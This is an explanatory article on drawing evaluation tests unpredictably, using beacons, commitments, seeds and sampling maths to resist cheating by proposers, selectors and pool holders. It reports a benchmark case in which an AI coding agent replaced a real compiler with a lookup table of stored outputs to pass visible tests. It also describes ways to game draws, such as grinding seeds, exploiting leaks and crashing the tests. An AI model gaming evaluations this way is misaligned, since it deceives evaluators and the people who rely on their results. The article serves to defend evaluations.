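# Choosing evaluation tests unpredictably: public randomness beacons, commit-reveal and independent in-system parties

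## Why the choice of tests must be unpredictable

Random selection of tests means running only some of the available tests on a piece of work, chosen by chance. Inspectors use it for shipments and factory goods, election officials use it to choose a few precincts to recount, and evaluators of software and AI models use it when running every test would cost too much or take too long. The proposer is the person, company or AI system that submits the work and gains if it passes. A proposer who can find out which tests will run, or influence the choice, can prepare the work for those tests alone, and a pass is then poor evidence about anything those tests don't cover.

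Evaluators can close this gap by deriving the choice of tests from a random value that nobody knew when the proposer submitted the work. They can take the value from a public service, generate it jointly with other parties, or leave it to a separate party inside the evaluation system. These options differ in who must be trusted and who can later verify that the draw was fair.

### A pool of 1,000 tests

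Suppose a proposer submits a candidate, which can be a model, program or system change, and an evaluator runs 100 tests on it from an item pool of 1,000. If the proposer knows in advance which 100 will run, they can build a candidate that passes those and fails the other 900. The candidate scores 100%, although its pass rate over the whole pool is 10%.

Now let the evaluator wait until the candidate is in and then draw 100 tests so that every set of 100 is equally likely. The same candidate passes 10 of the 100 on average, and more than 20 in fewer than one draw in a thousand. The chance that the draw lands on precisely the tests it can handle is 1 in C(1000, 100), the number of ways to choose 100 items from 1,000, which is about 6 × 10^139. The proposer no longer knows where to put the effort, so the only dependable way to pass is to handle the whole pool. (A candidate that fails just three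 of the 1,000 is a harder case, since a draw of 100 will usually miss all three; how many tests to draw depends on how small a fault the evaluator wants to catch.)

AI coding agents have already produced candidates of this kind. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 programming tasks, each with a suite of visible tests and a held-out suite that the agents never saw. In one run, where the task was to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that only looked up the stored outputs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run ranked versions by their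 visible score, so it selected the lookup table over the real compiler.

Zhao and colleagues found such deliberate exploits rare. Much more often, an agent built features that each passed their own test but failed in combination. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Part of that gap comes from the benchmark's design, because the held-out tests combine features that the visible tests exercise one at a time. Drawing tests at random from a single pool would not reproduce that part. Still, the case suggests that a gap can arise without any intent to cheat, if the proposer keeps improving the candidate against tests it knows are coming.

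### Secret tests and unpredictable draws

Tests are secret if the proposer has never seen them and they are not in a model's training data. A draw is unpredictable if nobody can tell beforehand which tests will run, which is possible even when the whole pool is public. An unpredictable draw lets the evaluator generalize from 100 results to the pool of 1,000 tests, while secrecy helps the evaluator generalize from the pool to the much larger range of tasks it represents.

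With a public pool, an unpredictable draw is enough when the evaluator only wants the proposer to pass the entire pool. If the pool is a complete list of requirements, or every crate in a shipment, a proposer who has prepared for all 1,000 items has done what the evaluator wanted. The draw is not enough when the proposer can memorise the pool. A lookup table with 1,000 entries is hardly more work than one with 100, and it passes every possible draw. This problem is common with language models because their training text often includes published tests. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could supply masked answers from a widely used multiple-choice exam in 57% of cases, well above chance.

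Secrecy alone is enough if the evaluator runs every secret test, which leaves no choice to predict, and the proposer learns too little from the result to prepare for a second attempt. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical-physics problems for language models, roughly fits this description. Its maintainers generate 1,200 test items from a secret key, run models on request and report only aggregate results. If the items leak, the maintainers can generate a new set from a new key.

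Fixed tests are unreliable when the proposer can tailor the candidate to them. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) attacked schemes that issue a cryptographic proof of a model's accuracy on a fixed audit dataset. Because the proof covered only that dataset, an attacker could engineer the training data to certify over 99% accuracy on it for a model that got less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution.

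An evaluator who runs only part of a pool, and who also wants to generalise beyond it, therefore needs both protections. However, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) notes that publishing a private benchmark's items risks contaminating future models, while keeping them secret stops outsiders from judging whether they are any good. Owners usually compromise by disclosing a random sample of the items, but outsiders then want to know who picked the sample.

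### Who may cheat

The proposer is the most obvious party to try to manipulate the choice of tests. Besides predicting the draw, a proposer can try many variants of a candidate and keep the one whose draw turns out well, which cryptographers call grinding.

The selector, meaning whoever or whatever decides which items to draw, is also open to suspicion. A selector can tip off the proposer or pick easy tests, but can also act against the proposer. In an example from *Unpredictable Sampling*, by the US standards institute NIST, port officials test one crate from a shipment of foreign fruit, find a dangerous pest and block the unloading, and the fruit rots. Later tests find no other infected crate, and the officials admit that an anonymous caller told them which crate to open. In another NIST example, a saboteur tampers with a single bottle of medicine and then gets that bottle into the supposedly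 random check, at enormous cost to the manufacturer. An outsider who can influence the selection can cause such harm even if the selector is honest.

Even an honest selector has reasons to give up discretion over which tests are chosen. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, public randomness prevents auditors from biasing a selection, protects them from accusations of bias, and protects the audited party from accusations of having known the selection in advance.

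The holder of the item pool can also cheat, by filling the pool with easy items, replacing awkward ones after learning the draw, or showing outsiders a hand-picked sample. Wohnig and colleagues warn that benchmark creators may collude with model creators and write tests that favour particular models. Karamuk and colleagues point out that having one outside auditor draw the sample does not solve the problem, because everyone else must then trust that auditor not to collude or make mistakes. A fair draw also cannot fix a bad pool, since it only samples what the pool contains. Karamuk and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the set of items the holder has registered, and leave it to other procedures to establish that this is the right set.

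The same party often holds several of these roles. A company that tests its own model on its own benchmark, with its own random number generator, holds all of them. A rigged draw usually harms someone else, namely the relying party, such as a customer or a regulator, who acts on the result but was not present at the draw.

### Four properties of a seed

A selector can pick 100 tests using a single random value, the seed, by computing the whole list from it with a fixed rule. If the candidate, the pool and the rule are all settled before anyone knows the seed, the fairness of the draw depends only on the fairness of the seed.

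Cryptographers have worked out the requirements for such a value in their work on randomness beacons, public services that publish a new random value at scheduled times. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes his ideal as a trusted third party that releases fresh randomness at regular intervals, with a guarantee that nobody can manipulate or predict it. *SoK* (Raikwar and Gligoroski, 2022), a survey of beacons that several parties run together, lists four security properties: unpredictability, bias-resistance, public verifiability and availability. These properties apply to a seed from any source.

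Unpredictability means that nobody can know the seed before a set time, so a leak breaks it. In *Breeding unicorns*, a threat analysis of beacons, Dharanikota, Jensen and colleagues (2020) rate the danger of an operator giving some parties the output early, perhaps for money, at 14 on a scale that ends at 15. The scores are their own judgement and serve mainly for ranking. An hour's warning of the 100 tests may be enough for a proposer to adapt the candidate to them, but the warning is far less useful once the candidate is fixed.

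Bias-resistance means that nobody can steer the seed towards a value they like. It differs from unpredictability. Nobody can steer last week's lottery numbers, for example, but everyone knows them. A seed can also be unpredictable and still be open to steering. Suppose several people each announce a number and the seed is the last three digits of the sum. Nobody can predict the seed while numbers are still coming in, but whoever speaks last can add up the others and choose a number that produces any seed they want. Dharanikota and colleagues call this a last-draw attack. For bias-resistance, Raikwar and Gligoroski require that no efficient algorithm that has seen all earlier outputs can guess any bit of the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2, and that no bit comes out as 0 with probability noticeably above 1/2.

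The simplest beacon is a single trusted machine that generates and signs random numbers. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) notes that the machine's owner, or anyone who breaks into it, can predict or influence future numbers.

Public verifiability means that a relying party can check afterwards that the seed is genuine. This is difficult because a random number doesn't show how it was generated. Dharanikota and colleagues observe that when an operator uses a private source, users cannot reliably distinguish its output from values carefully crafted to look random. A selector could try a thousand seeds in private, keep the one that draws the easiest tests, and publish a list that would pass any statistical test of randomness.

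Availability means that the seed arrives when the evaluator needs it. An operator may shut the service down, which everyone will notice, or may hold back only the outputs it dislikes, which Dharanikota and colleagues consider hard to detect or prove. A missing seed does more than delay the evaluation if the evaluator responds by taking another, because anyone who can block an output can then steer the choice of tests by rejecting draws until they get one they prefer.

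### Hashes, commitments, signatures and pseudorandom generators

All the methods for producing and checking a seed use the same few cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common standard SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. An evaluator who publishes the fingerprint of an item pool can therefore show later that the pool has not changed.

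A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a value without showing it. A plain hash will not do if the value is easy to guess. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose that AI judges commit to their scores before they learn which model wrote the answer. If a score can take only a few values, anyone could hash each possible score and see which one matches. The judge therefore combines the score with a secret random string, called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two together:

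commitment = hash(salt, value)

The judge opens the commitment by revealing the score and salt, and anyone can then recompute the hash. The judge cannot switch to a different score, because that would require a second input with the same hash. Karamuk and colleagues give every item in a private pool its own 32-byte salt, so the holder can open the items that a draw selects and keep the rest hidden.

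A digital signature is a short code, attached to a message, that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the message is true. A server can validly sign a false registration time, which is why Karamuk and colleagues treat honest timekeeping as a separate assumption.

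A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long stream of numbers that no practical test can distinguish from true randomness. The same seed always gives the same stream, so anyone who knows the seed and the rule can repeat the draw and should get the same 100 tests. The stream is only as unpredictable as the seed. A four-digit seed allows at most 10,000 different draws, and a proposer could compute them all in advance.

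### Where the seed can come from

An evaluator has three main sources of randomness. It can name a future round of a public randomness beacon (a scheduled output, which NIST calls a pulse) and use whatever value the beacon publishes then. It can use a commit-reveal procedure, in which several parties each publish a commitment to a secret number, open the commitments after all of them are in, and combine the numbers into a seed. It can also leave the draw to an in-system party, which is part of the evaluation system but separate from the proposer, such as an official, a software service, a hardware module or another AI model.

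## Fixing the candidate, the pool and the drawing rule first

Whichever source the evaluator uses, the seed has to be generated after the candidate, the item pool and the drawing rule are fixed. The evaluator first freezes the candidate, usually by publishing its hash, so that the proposer can't change it unnoticed. The evaluator then freezes the item pool, including the order and numbering of the items, and publishes the drawing rule, which specifies the source of the seed and exactly how to turn it into a list of tests.

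The hash has to cover everything that affects the candidate's behaviour. For an AI model, that means the weights, system prompt, tools and sampling settings. Otherwise, a proposer could freeze the weights and adapt the prompt to the tests.

The evaluator should often freeze the pool before the candidate is frozen. A pool holder who has already seen the candidate can choose items to help it pass or make it fail. If the items are secret, the holder can publish a hash of the pool beforehand without revealing any items to the proposer.

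### What goes wrong when a step is late

If a beacon publishes its value while the proposer is still working on the candidate, and the draw depends only on that value, the proposer can compute the 100 tests and prepare for them. Mixing the candidate's hash into the seed means that nobody can compute the list until the candidate is finished, but it also lets the proposer try many draws, because any edit to a program changes its hash, even one that doesn't affect what the program does. If the draw includes a test that the program fails, the proposer can add a space to a comment and compute a new draw. With a model, the proposer can change the last digit of one weight. Each try takes a fraction of a second, so a proposer whose candidate has a handful of faults can soon find a draw that misses them all. Mixing in the hash doesn't cause this problem if the beacon value appears after the freeze,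 because a proposer with one frozen candidate then gets only one draw.

A late change to the pool can help a cheat just as much. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has dealt with this problem for over twenty years because it chooses the ten voting members of its nominations committee by lot. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (RFC 3797; Eastlake, 2004) describes the method. An administrator publishes a numbered list of the volunteers, allows time for disputes about who belongs on it, and announces the algorithm and the future lottery drawings that will supply the randomness. After the lotteries, anyone can repeat the calculation.

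Eastlake insists that the numbering not change after publication. Adding or deleting one name alters the length of the list, which can change every selection. An administrator who already knew the lottery numbers could therefore pick a different committee by deciding where to insert a late name. Eastlake recommends putting all doubtful names on the list and keeping them there. If the draw selects someone who is ineligible, the administrator skips that person and takes the next one, so each doubtful name affects at most one place.

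In 2025, the chair of the IETF's nominating committee, Benno Overeinder, moved the committee's lottery dates after feedback about timing, so that all of them fell after 7 July, the last day for contesting the list of eligible volunteers (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process*, 2025). He published 192 names in the exact order that the draw would use (IETF, *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers*, 2025). He warned that he would have to choose new seeds if a volunteer missing from the list made a valid claim after the first lottery numbers were out.

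That protects the draw against a changed list, but it also lets anyone holding a valid claim in reserve force a redraw. Eastlake (2024) closed this gap in a draft successor to RFC 3797 by requiring the administrator to reject every late claim, even if the delay was not the claimant's fault. The draft expired without replacing the 2004 method, which the IETF used again in July 2026, according to its *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026).

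An ambiguous deadline can also affect the draw. RIPE, a community of European network operators, used the same method in December 2024, and one volunteer submitted a form very close to the cut-off. RIPE reported that the chair had to decide which time zone the deadline referred to, and chose UTC. Admitting or refusing one entry changes the length of the list, so this kind of ambiguity is harmless only if someone resolves it before the seed appears.

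The third mistake is to leave the drawing rule undecided, or to let the selector run it in private. Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that an official can re-run a randomised program until they like the output. A computer can try thousands or millions of values in minutes, whereas a lottery machine with numbered balls yields only a few an hour.

Kroll and colleagues would have such a program compute all its random choices from one recorded seed that the official can't control. An official who knows the seed can still work out the random values in advance and rearrange the cases so that each one receives a convenient value. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest that the official commit to the order of the cases before anyone chooses the seed. The numbering of tests should also be fixed before the draw. Otherwise, a pool holder can decide afterwards which test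 is "number 417", and so choose the tests even though the numbers were drawn at random.

### NIST's generic procedure

NIST describes the whole sequence in three steps:

1. Publish a statement S that describes the operation in full and names a future time t.
2. At time t, take the beacon's output R and compute the seed Z = Hash(S || R), where || means that S and R are joined end to end.
3. Carry out the operation as S describes it, using Z as the seed for all the pseudorandom numbers it needs.

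For a draw of tests, S should contain the hashes of the candidate and the pool, the number of tests to draw, the exact drawing rule and the beacon round. (NIST also describes a variant with a secret value, which prevents even the beacon's operator from predicting the seed.)

Hashing S together with R ties the seed to one exact statement, whereas using R alone would only make the draw unpredictable. If the evaluator later swaps the pool or changes the number of tests, and presents the altered statement as the original, the altered statement produces a different seed and the list of tests no longer matches. The hash also gives different seeds to evaluations that use the same round but have different statements. With R alone, two evaluators who applied the same rule to different pools of 1,000 items would draw the same item numbers.

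The hash does not prove that the evaluator published S before R appeared. If nobody can establish the date, the evaluator can reword S after seeing R and get a new draw each time. S therefore needs a publication date that outsiders can trust. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. An evaluator could also publish fifty slightly different statements before R appears and later mention only the one with the best draw. To prevent this, the relying party needs to know where all statements appear and how many the evaluator may make for one candidate.

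The statement must also cover what happens if the seed does not arrive. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* records that NIST's beacon produced no pulses from 26 December 2018 until late January 2019 because of a US government shutdown. An evaluator who had named a round in that gap without naming a substitute would have had to improvise one, and could have been accused of choosing it for its result. For the RIPE draw, Žorž (2024) stated beforehand, in *Announcement from the RIPE NomCom 2025*, that he would leave out one of the three lotteries if it produced no numbers, and would repeat the process with later drawings if two or more failed.

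Eastlake (2004) warns against using stock prices as a source of randomness, because trading suspensions, mergers and changes of unit have left administrators unsure which figure to use. He suggests using only three or four sources, since each extra source is another that can fail. The last source to report should supply a large share of the randomness. Otherwise, someone with slight influence over it could work out which committee each remaining outcome would produce and push for the one they preferred.

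### Turning a seed into a list of tests

The drawing rule has to convert the pseudorandom numbers computed from the seed into items. The usual rule is a partial Fisher-Yates shuffle. It starts with the items in their frozen order and swaps the item in position 1 with the item at a position chosen at random from the whole list. It then swaps the item in position 2 with the item at a position chosen at random from position 2 onwards, and continues until the first 100 positions hold the sample. The shuffle is partial because it stops there. No item can come up twice, and if each position is chosen uniformly, every set of 100 is equally likely.

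Computers generate numbers in ranges such as 0 to 65,535, which rarely divide evenly by the size of the pool. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items and the program divides each number by 1,000 and keeps the remainder. Because 65,536 is 65 × 1,000 + 536, 536 of the items have 66 numbers leading to them, while the other 464 have only 65. Programmers call this modulo bias. Rejection sampling removes it by discarding any number from 65,000 upwards, which belongs to the incomplete last block of 1,000, and reading the next number from the stream.

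The bias is negligible even without rejection if the numbers are large. Eastlake takes remainders of 128-bit hash values, and with 25 volunteers the favoured ones gain less than one part in 10^37. But rejection sampling makes the choice exactly uniform and takes almost no extra computation.

A draw of three items from ten can be done by hand. Let the statement S be "ab" and the beacon value R be "c". The SHA-256 hash of "abc" begins ba7816bf in hexadecimal, where the letters a to f stand for 10 to 15. Each digit of the hash gives a random number from 0 to 15, and 0 means the first position still open.

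| Draw | Open positions | Digits read | Swap | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 |
| 1 | 1 to 10 | b (11) and a (10) rejected, 7 kept | positions 1 and 8 | 8 2 3 4 5 6 7 1 9 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 8 kept | positions 2 and 10 | 8 10 3 4 5 6 7 1 9 2 |
| 3 | 3 to 10 | 1 kept | positions 3 and 4 | 8 10 4 3 5 6 7 1 9 2 |

The drawn tests are items 8, 10 and 4. With ten positions open, only the digits 0 to 9 are usable, and with nine open, only 0 to 8. With eight open, all sixteen digits are usable because 16 is twice 8, and the rule takes the remainder after division by 8. If the program had taken remainders throughout, the digit b would have given 11 − 10 = 1 and selected item 2 first. Items 1 to 6 would each have had a 2 in 16 chance of coming first, compared with 1 in 16 for each of items 7 to 10.

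Eastlake's rule deletes each selected entry and closes the gap instead of swapping. Given the same three numbers (7, 8 and 1), it selects items 8, 10 and 2. Both rules are fair, but an evaluator who waits to see the seed before deciding between them has two draws to choose from. Ten harmless-looking decisions with two options each could give up to 1,024 draws. Published results can leave a similar choice, because lotteries sometimes report their numbers in the order drawn and sometimes in numerical order, so Eastlake requires everyone to sort them before hashing. The safest drawing rule is a short program, published in full with a sample input and its correct output.

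The seed also needs to be long enough. Eastlake calculates that choosing ten people out of 100 completely at random takes 44 random bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections. By the same formula, choosing 100 tests out of 1,000 takes about 464 bits, so a 256-bit seed can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible sets. This does no practical harm if the pseudorandom generator is sound, because 2^256 seeds are far too many to search.

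### Drawing separately from each type of test

A plain draw can miss a rare type of test. If 20 of the 1,000 items concern one fault, a draw of 100 contains none of them about 12% of the time. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the pool into strata, one for each type of test, and drawing a fixed number from each.

In the US Diversity Visa Lottery, as Kroll and colleagues describe it, the State Department sorts applicants into six regional groups, puts each group into random order, and takes from the top of each list the number that a formula allots to the region. In some years it goes further down the lists because winners fail the eligibility screening or drop out.

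The evaluator must assign items to strata and set how many to draw from each before the seed exists, or a selector could move awkward items into a stratum with a low sampling rate. Each stratum can have its own stream of random numbers, for example from Hash(Z || name of the stratum), so that a rejected number in one doesn't affect the draw in another. If the evaluator samples some strata more heavily than others, the overall score has to weight each stratum's pass rate by its share of the pool. Very small strata also make the draw easier to predict. If the rule draws two items from a stratum of three, a proposer who guesses that a particular item will be drawn has a two-in-three chance of being right.

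### The LLM Olympiad

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes the same order for large language models (LLMs), but without a random draw. The proposal is modelled on the international school olympiads, where contestants know the subject and the rules but see the problems only on the day. Organisers would publish a syllabus in advance, with the input format, the budgets and the scoring method. They would then invite outsiders to contribute tasks, and a committee would select some, seal them in an encrypted archive and publish its hash. Entrants would have to freeze their models before seeing any task or learning what types of task to expect. The organisers would run all the models on the same test software and release the tasks and code afterwards.

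Cruz and Aji want the freeze partly because developers otherwise test many versions and publish only the best. They cite evidence that providers tried up to 27 private variants on one public leaderboard before releasing a model. A developer could still compare variants in private before an olympiad, but not on the olympiad's own tasks. They also cite a study to show why fresh tasks matter. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 13% on new school maths problems closely modelled on a public set.

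The freeze is easier to enforce when the developer hands over the weights, because the organisers can run exactly what they received. If the developer only provides access to a model on its own servers, the organisers have to trust that it hasn't changed the model or routed requests elsewhere. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few items during the test to detect changes, though they accept that this offers no guarantee. They would report the two groups of models separately.

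Cruz and Aji's proposal is a position paper, and they report no trial run. The published hash would show that nobody had altered the tasks after sealing them, but relying parties would still have to trust the committee to keep the tasks secret and choose them well. Cruz and Aji acknowledge that with only a handful of tasks, the ranking may reflect the capabilities the committee happened to include. The committee could reduce its discretion by sealing a much larger pool and using a later beacon value to select which tasks run, although it would still choose the pool.

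### Tests missing from the pool

None of these steps protects against a pool that leaves out tests the model fails. Suppose a company has 1,050 tests for its own model and the model fails 50 of them. The company removes those 50, publishes the hash of the remaining 1,000 and lets a beacon choose 100. The model passes every possible draw. An outsider can confirm that the company froze the pool in time, used the right seed and followed the rule, but those checks won't reveal the missing 50. Padding the pool has a similar but weaker effect. Adding 1,000 trivial tests to a pool of 1,000 halves the average number of tests in a draw that the model fails.

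Kroll and colleagues note that in the visa lottery, it is harder to prove that the entries match the people who applied than to prove that the draw was fair. The operator could add invented entries and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked.

The pool therefore needs to be checked too, preferably before the draw. If it is public, the evaluator can allow time for objections, as the IETF does, and leave disputed tests in. If there is an independent list of what the tests should cover, such as a set of legal requirements, outsiders can compare the pool with it. Cruz and Aji propose taking tasks from outside contributors and requiring a minimum from each family of capabilities, so that no single skill dominates. If the pool is secret, most outsiders cannot check it until it is released.

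Tests can also drop out after the draw. NIST warns that a selected element may turn out to be unavailable, and the usual answer is to take the next item in the shuffled order. In the worked example the next digit is 6, which makes item 2 the first substitute. But once the seed is public, everyone knows which item that is. Eastlake's 2024 draft addresses the equivalent problem with volunteers. Someone who declines to serve would in effect hand the seat to a known person, so the draft offers an optional second random selection. A proposer could similarly exploit substitution by building a candidate that crashes the test software on any test it can't pass. The drawing rule should therefore count a crash caused by the candidate as a failure, and allow a substitute only for faults that the candidate could not have caused.

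## How many tests to draw, and what extra tries do to the odds

The right number of tests depends on how the evaluator will use the result. If a single failure disqualifies the candidate, the draw should have a good chance of including at least one test that the candidate would fail. If the evaluator reports an average score, the draw has to be large enough to make that score precise.

### The chance of catching a fault

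Suppose the pool has n items, the candidate would fail k of them, and the evaluator draws m. There are C(n, m) possible draws, all equally likely. A draw misses every fault only if all m items come from the n − k that the candidate passes, and C(n − k, m) draws do so. The chance of hitting at least one fault is therefore

P = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

With ten items, two faults and a draw of three, 56 of the 120 possible draws miss both faults, so P is 64/120, or about 53%. For a pool of 1,000 items, the formula gives these chances:

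| Tests drawn | 1 fault | 5 faults | 10 faults | 50 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | over 0.999 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |

Karamuk and colleagues use the same formula for audits of private data. They conclude that a random audit is good at detecting widespread manipulation but likely to miss a handful of bad items. If only one of 1,000 items is faulty, the evaluator would have to run 950 of them to have a 95% chance of catching it.

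For a given rate of faults, the size of the pool hardly affects the chance of catching a faulty candidate. If the candidate fails 1% of the items, a draw of 100 catches it with probability 0.65 in a pool of 1,000, 0.64 in a pool of 10,000 and 0.63 in much larger pools. In a very large pool, each drawn test has a 99% chance of missing, so m tests all miss with probability 0.99^m. That falls below 5% when m exceeds ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1, so 299 tests give a 95% chance of catching a 1% failure rate. A pool of 1,000 needs only 258, because each passed test leaves a higher share of faults among the rest.

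Computer scientists use the same effect to check on companies that store other people's data. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a client can test whether a server still holds a file by asking about randomly chosen blocks, without downloading the whole file. If the server has lost 1% of the blocks, checking 459 random blocks will reveal the loss with 99% probability, however large the file is.

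The formula also shows how much evidence a clean result provides. A candidate that passes all 100 tests drawn from 1,000 may still have faults, but one with 29 or more would have failed at least one drawn test at least 95% of the time. An evaluator who needs to rule out a smaller number of faults has to draw more tests.

These figures assume that a faulty item always shows its fault when the evaluator runs it, but AI models often answer the same question differently on different runs. If a candidate has ten faulty items and fails each one only half the time, the probability that a draw of 100 catches it falls from 0.65 to 0.40.

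They also assume a draw of fixed size. An evaluator could instead include each item independently with a probability of, for example, 10%. This makes little difference in a large pool with few faults, but it can matter in a small one. Karamuk and colleagues give the example of 100 items, half of them bad, and a sampling rate of 1%. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one with probability 0.50, while sampling each item independently finds at least one with probability 0.395, mainly because it often selects nothing.

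### The precision of an average score

An average score from a random draw varies from one draw to the next. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For a candidate that passes a share s of the pool, it is

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/m)

With a true score of 80% and 100 tests, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. About 95% of draws would give a score within 8 points of the true one, between 72% and 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests. (If the 100 tests come from a pool of only 1,000, and the evaluator wants the score on that pool alone, the standard error is slightly smaller, at 3.8 points.)

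A score from a small test set can be too coarse to show much besides gross failure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents improve other agents and a program checks the results on tests that the agents never see. The largest suite had 19 of these hidden tests. The others had four to eight, so a single test moved the score by 12 to 25 points.

The formula also assumes that each result adds new information. If an evaluator runs 100 tests ten times each and treats the outcomes as 1,000 separate tests, the standard error will be too small, because repeated runs of the same test tend to agree. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for this. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, the corrected standard error can be more than three times the uncorrected one. In its re-analysis of a public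 comparison of several models, a third of the differences between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

### Choosing the best of several draws

All of this assumes one draw. Suppose the proposer can get g independent draws and keep the most favourable, for example by grinding when the evaluator has taken the steps in the wrong order. If one draw catches the candidate with probability P, all g draws catch it with probability P^g. The proposer escapes if at least one draw misses, which has probability

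escape = 1 − P^g

A candidate with ten faults has a 0.35 chance of escaping detection when 100 tests are drawn from 1,000. Five tries raise that chance to 1 − 0.653^5, or 0.88. With fifty faults, five tries raise it from 0.0045 to 0.022.

A simple upper limit is often enough for planning. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so g tries give an escape chance of at most g times that of a single draw, even if the draws are not independent. For fifty faults and five tries, the limit is 5 × 0.0045 = 0.0225, which is close to the exact figure. For ten faults and five tries, it is 1.75, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

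An evaluator who knows the number of tries can use the limit to work out how many more tests to draw. Suppose a candidate with ten faults should escape at most 5% of the time. With one try, this takes 258 tests from the pool of 1,000. If the proposer may get five tries, each draw should miss all ten faults at most 1% of the time, which takes 368 tests.

Drawing more tests is not enough if the proposer can retry the draw without limit. A candidate that fails 100 of the 1,000 items has a true score of 90%, but a random draw of 100 items will miss every failure about once in 68,000 tries. A computer can try that many seeds in a moment, and a proposer who gets a million tries is almost certain to find a draw that gives the candidate a perfect score.

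Extra tries can also inflate average scores. If the standard error is 4 points, the best of five draws averages almost 5 points above the true score, and the best of ten averages about 6 points above it.

Extra tries also weaken the threat of punishment. Karamuk and colleagues consider a cheat who gains G if a bad item goes unnoticed and loses R if the audit finds it. Cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of being caught is at least G/(G + R). At a 10% chance, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain. If the cheat can make five hidden attempts and show only the best, the audit catches the cheat only if it would catch all five, a 1 in 100,000 chance. The penalty would then have to be at least 99,999 times the gain. Limiting the number of attempts therefore does far more to deter cheating than raising the penalty.

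### Seeds with too few values

If a seed has few possible values, the proposer can compute every possible draw in advance, even without any influence over which one comes up. A single-digit seed, for example, allows only ten possible lists of 100 tests. Together they cover about 65% of a pool of 1,000, so the proposer can ignore the other 35%.

A four-digit seed gives 10,000 possible lists, which together will almost certainly cover every item. But the proposer can store them all and look for a match once testing begins. About ten of the lists start with any given item, and the second item usually leaves only one, so after two tests the proposer usually knows the other 98. This matters if the candidate can change during the evaluation, for instance because it is a model running on the proposer's servers.

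A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values. A computer that generates a million lists a second can try every value in about 72 minutes, and four observed items are usually enough to identify the seed.

A 256-bit seed has too many possible values to search, but the evaluator has to check that the software uses all 256 bits. A program that keeps only 32 bits can make at most 2^32 different draws. The way software samples can also introduce bias. In *Random problems with R*, Ottoboni and Stark (2018) found that version 3.5.1 of the statistics program R chose items by scaling up a random fraction with at most 2^32 possible values. This caused a slight bias, similar to modulo bias, that grows with the size of the pool.

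### Knowing half of the draw

Leaks can be partial. Suppose an insider tells the proposer 50 of the 100 tests before the freeze, and the proposer makes sure the candidate passes them. Only the other 50 tests, drawn at random from the remaining 950 items, can then reveal a fault. If the candidate fails k of those 950 items, the chance of catching it is 1 − C(950 − k, 50)/C(950, 50).

| | 1 fault | 10 faults | 50 faults |
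|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, no leak | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.996 |
| Caught, half the draw leaked | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Escapes, no leak | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.0045 |
| Escapes, half the draw leaked | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.062 |

The leak leaves the evaluator with roughly the protection of a draw half the size. The chance of escape grows by the largest factor where the draw used to be most reliable. With fifty faults, escape becomes about fourteen times as likely. Drawing 200 tests, of which the proposer knows 100, would bring the chance of catching ten faults back up to 0.69.

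If half of the items leak to the proposer, a candidate's average score moves halfway to 100%. A candidate that would pass 60% of the items without the leak will score about 80%, since it passes all of the leaked half and 60% of the rest.

Knowing which items will not run can be even more useful. A proposer who learns that the draw will come entirely from one half of the pool can submit a candidate that fails all 500 items in the other half, and none of those failures will be tested. The evaluator should therefore also treat hints about excluded items as leaks.

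### Wear on the pool

Evaluators often use the same pool for many candidates, or for many versions of one candidate. If proposers see the tests that run, each draw reveals more of the pool. A given item escapes one draw with probability 1 − m/n, so the expected share of the pool seen after T draws is

share seen = 1 − (1 − m/n)^T

When each draw takes 100 of 1,000 items, proposers have seen about 65% of the pool after 10 draws and 90% after 22.

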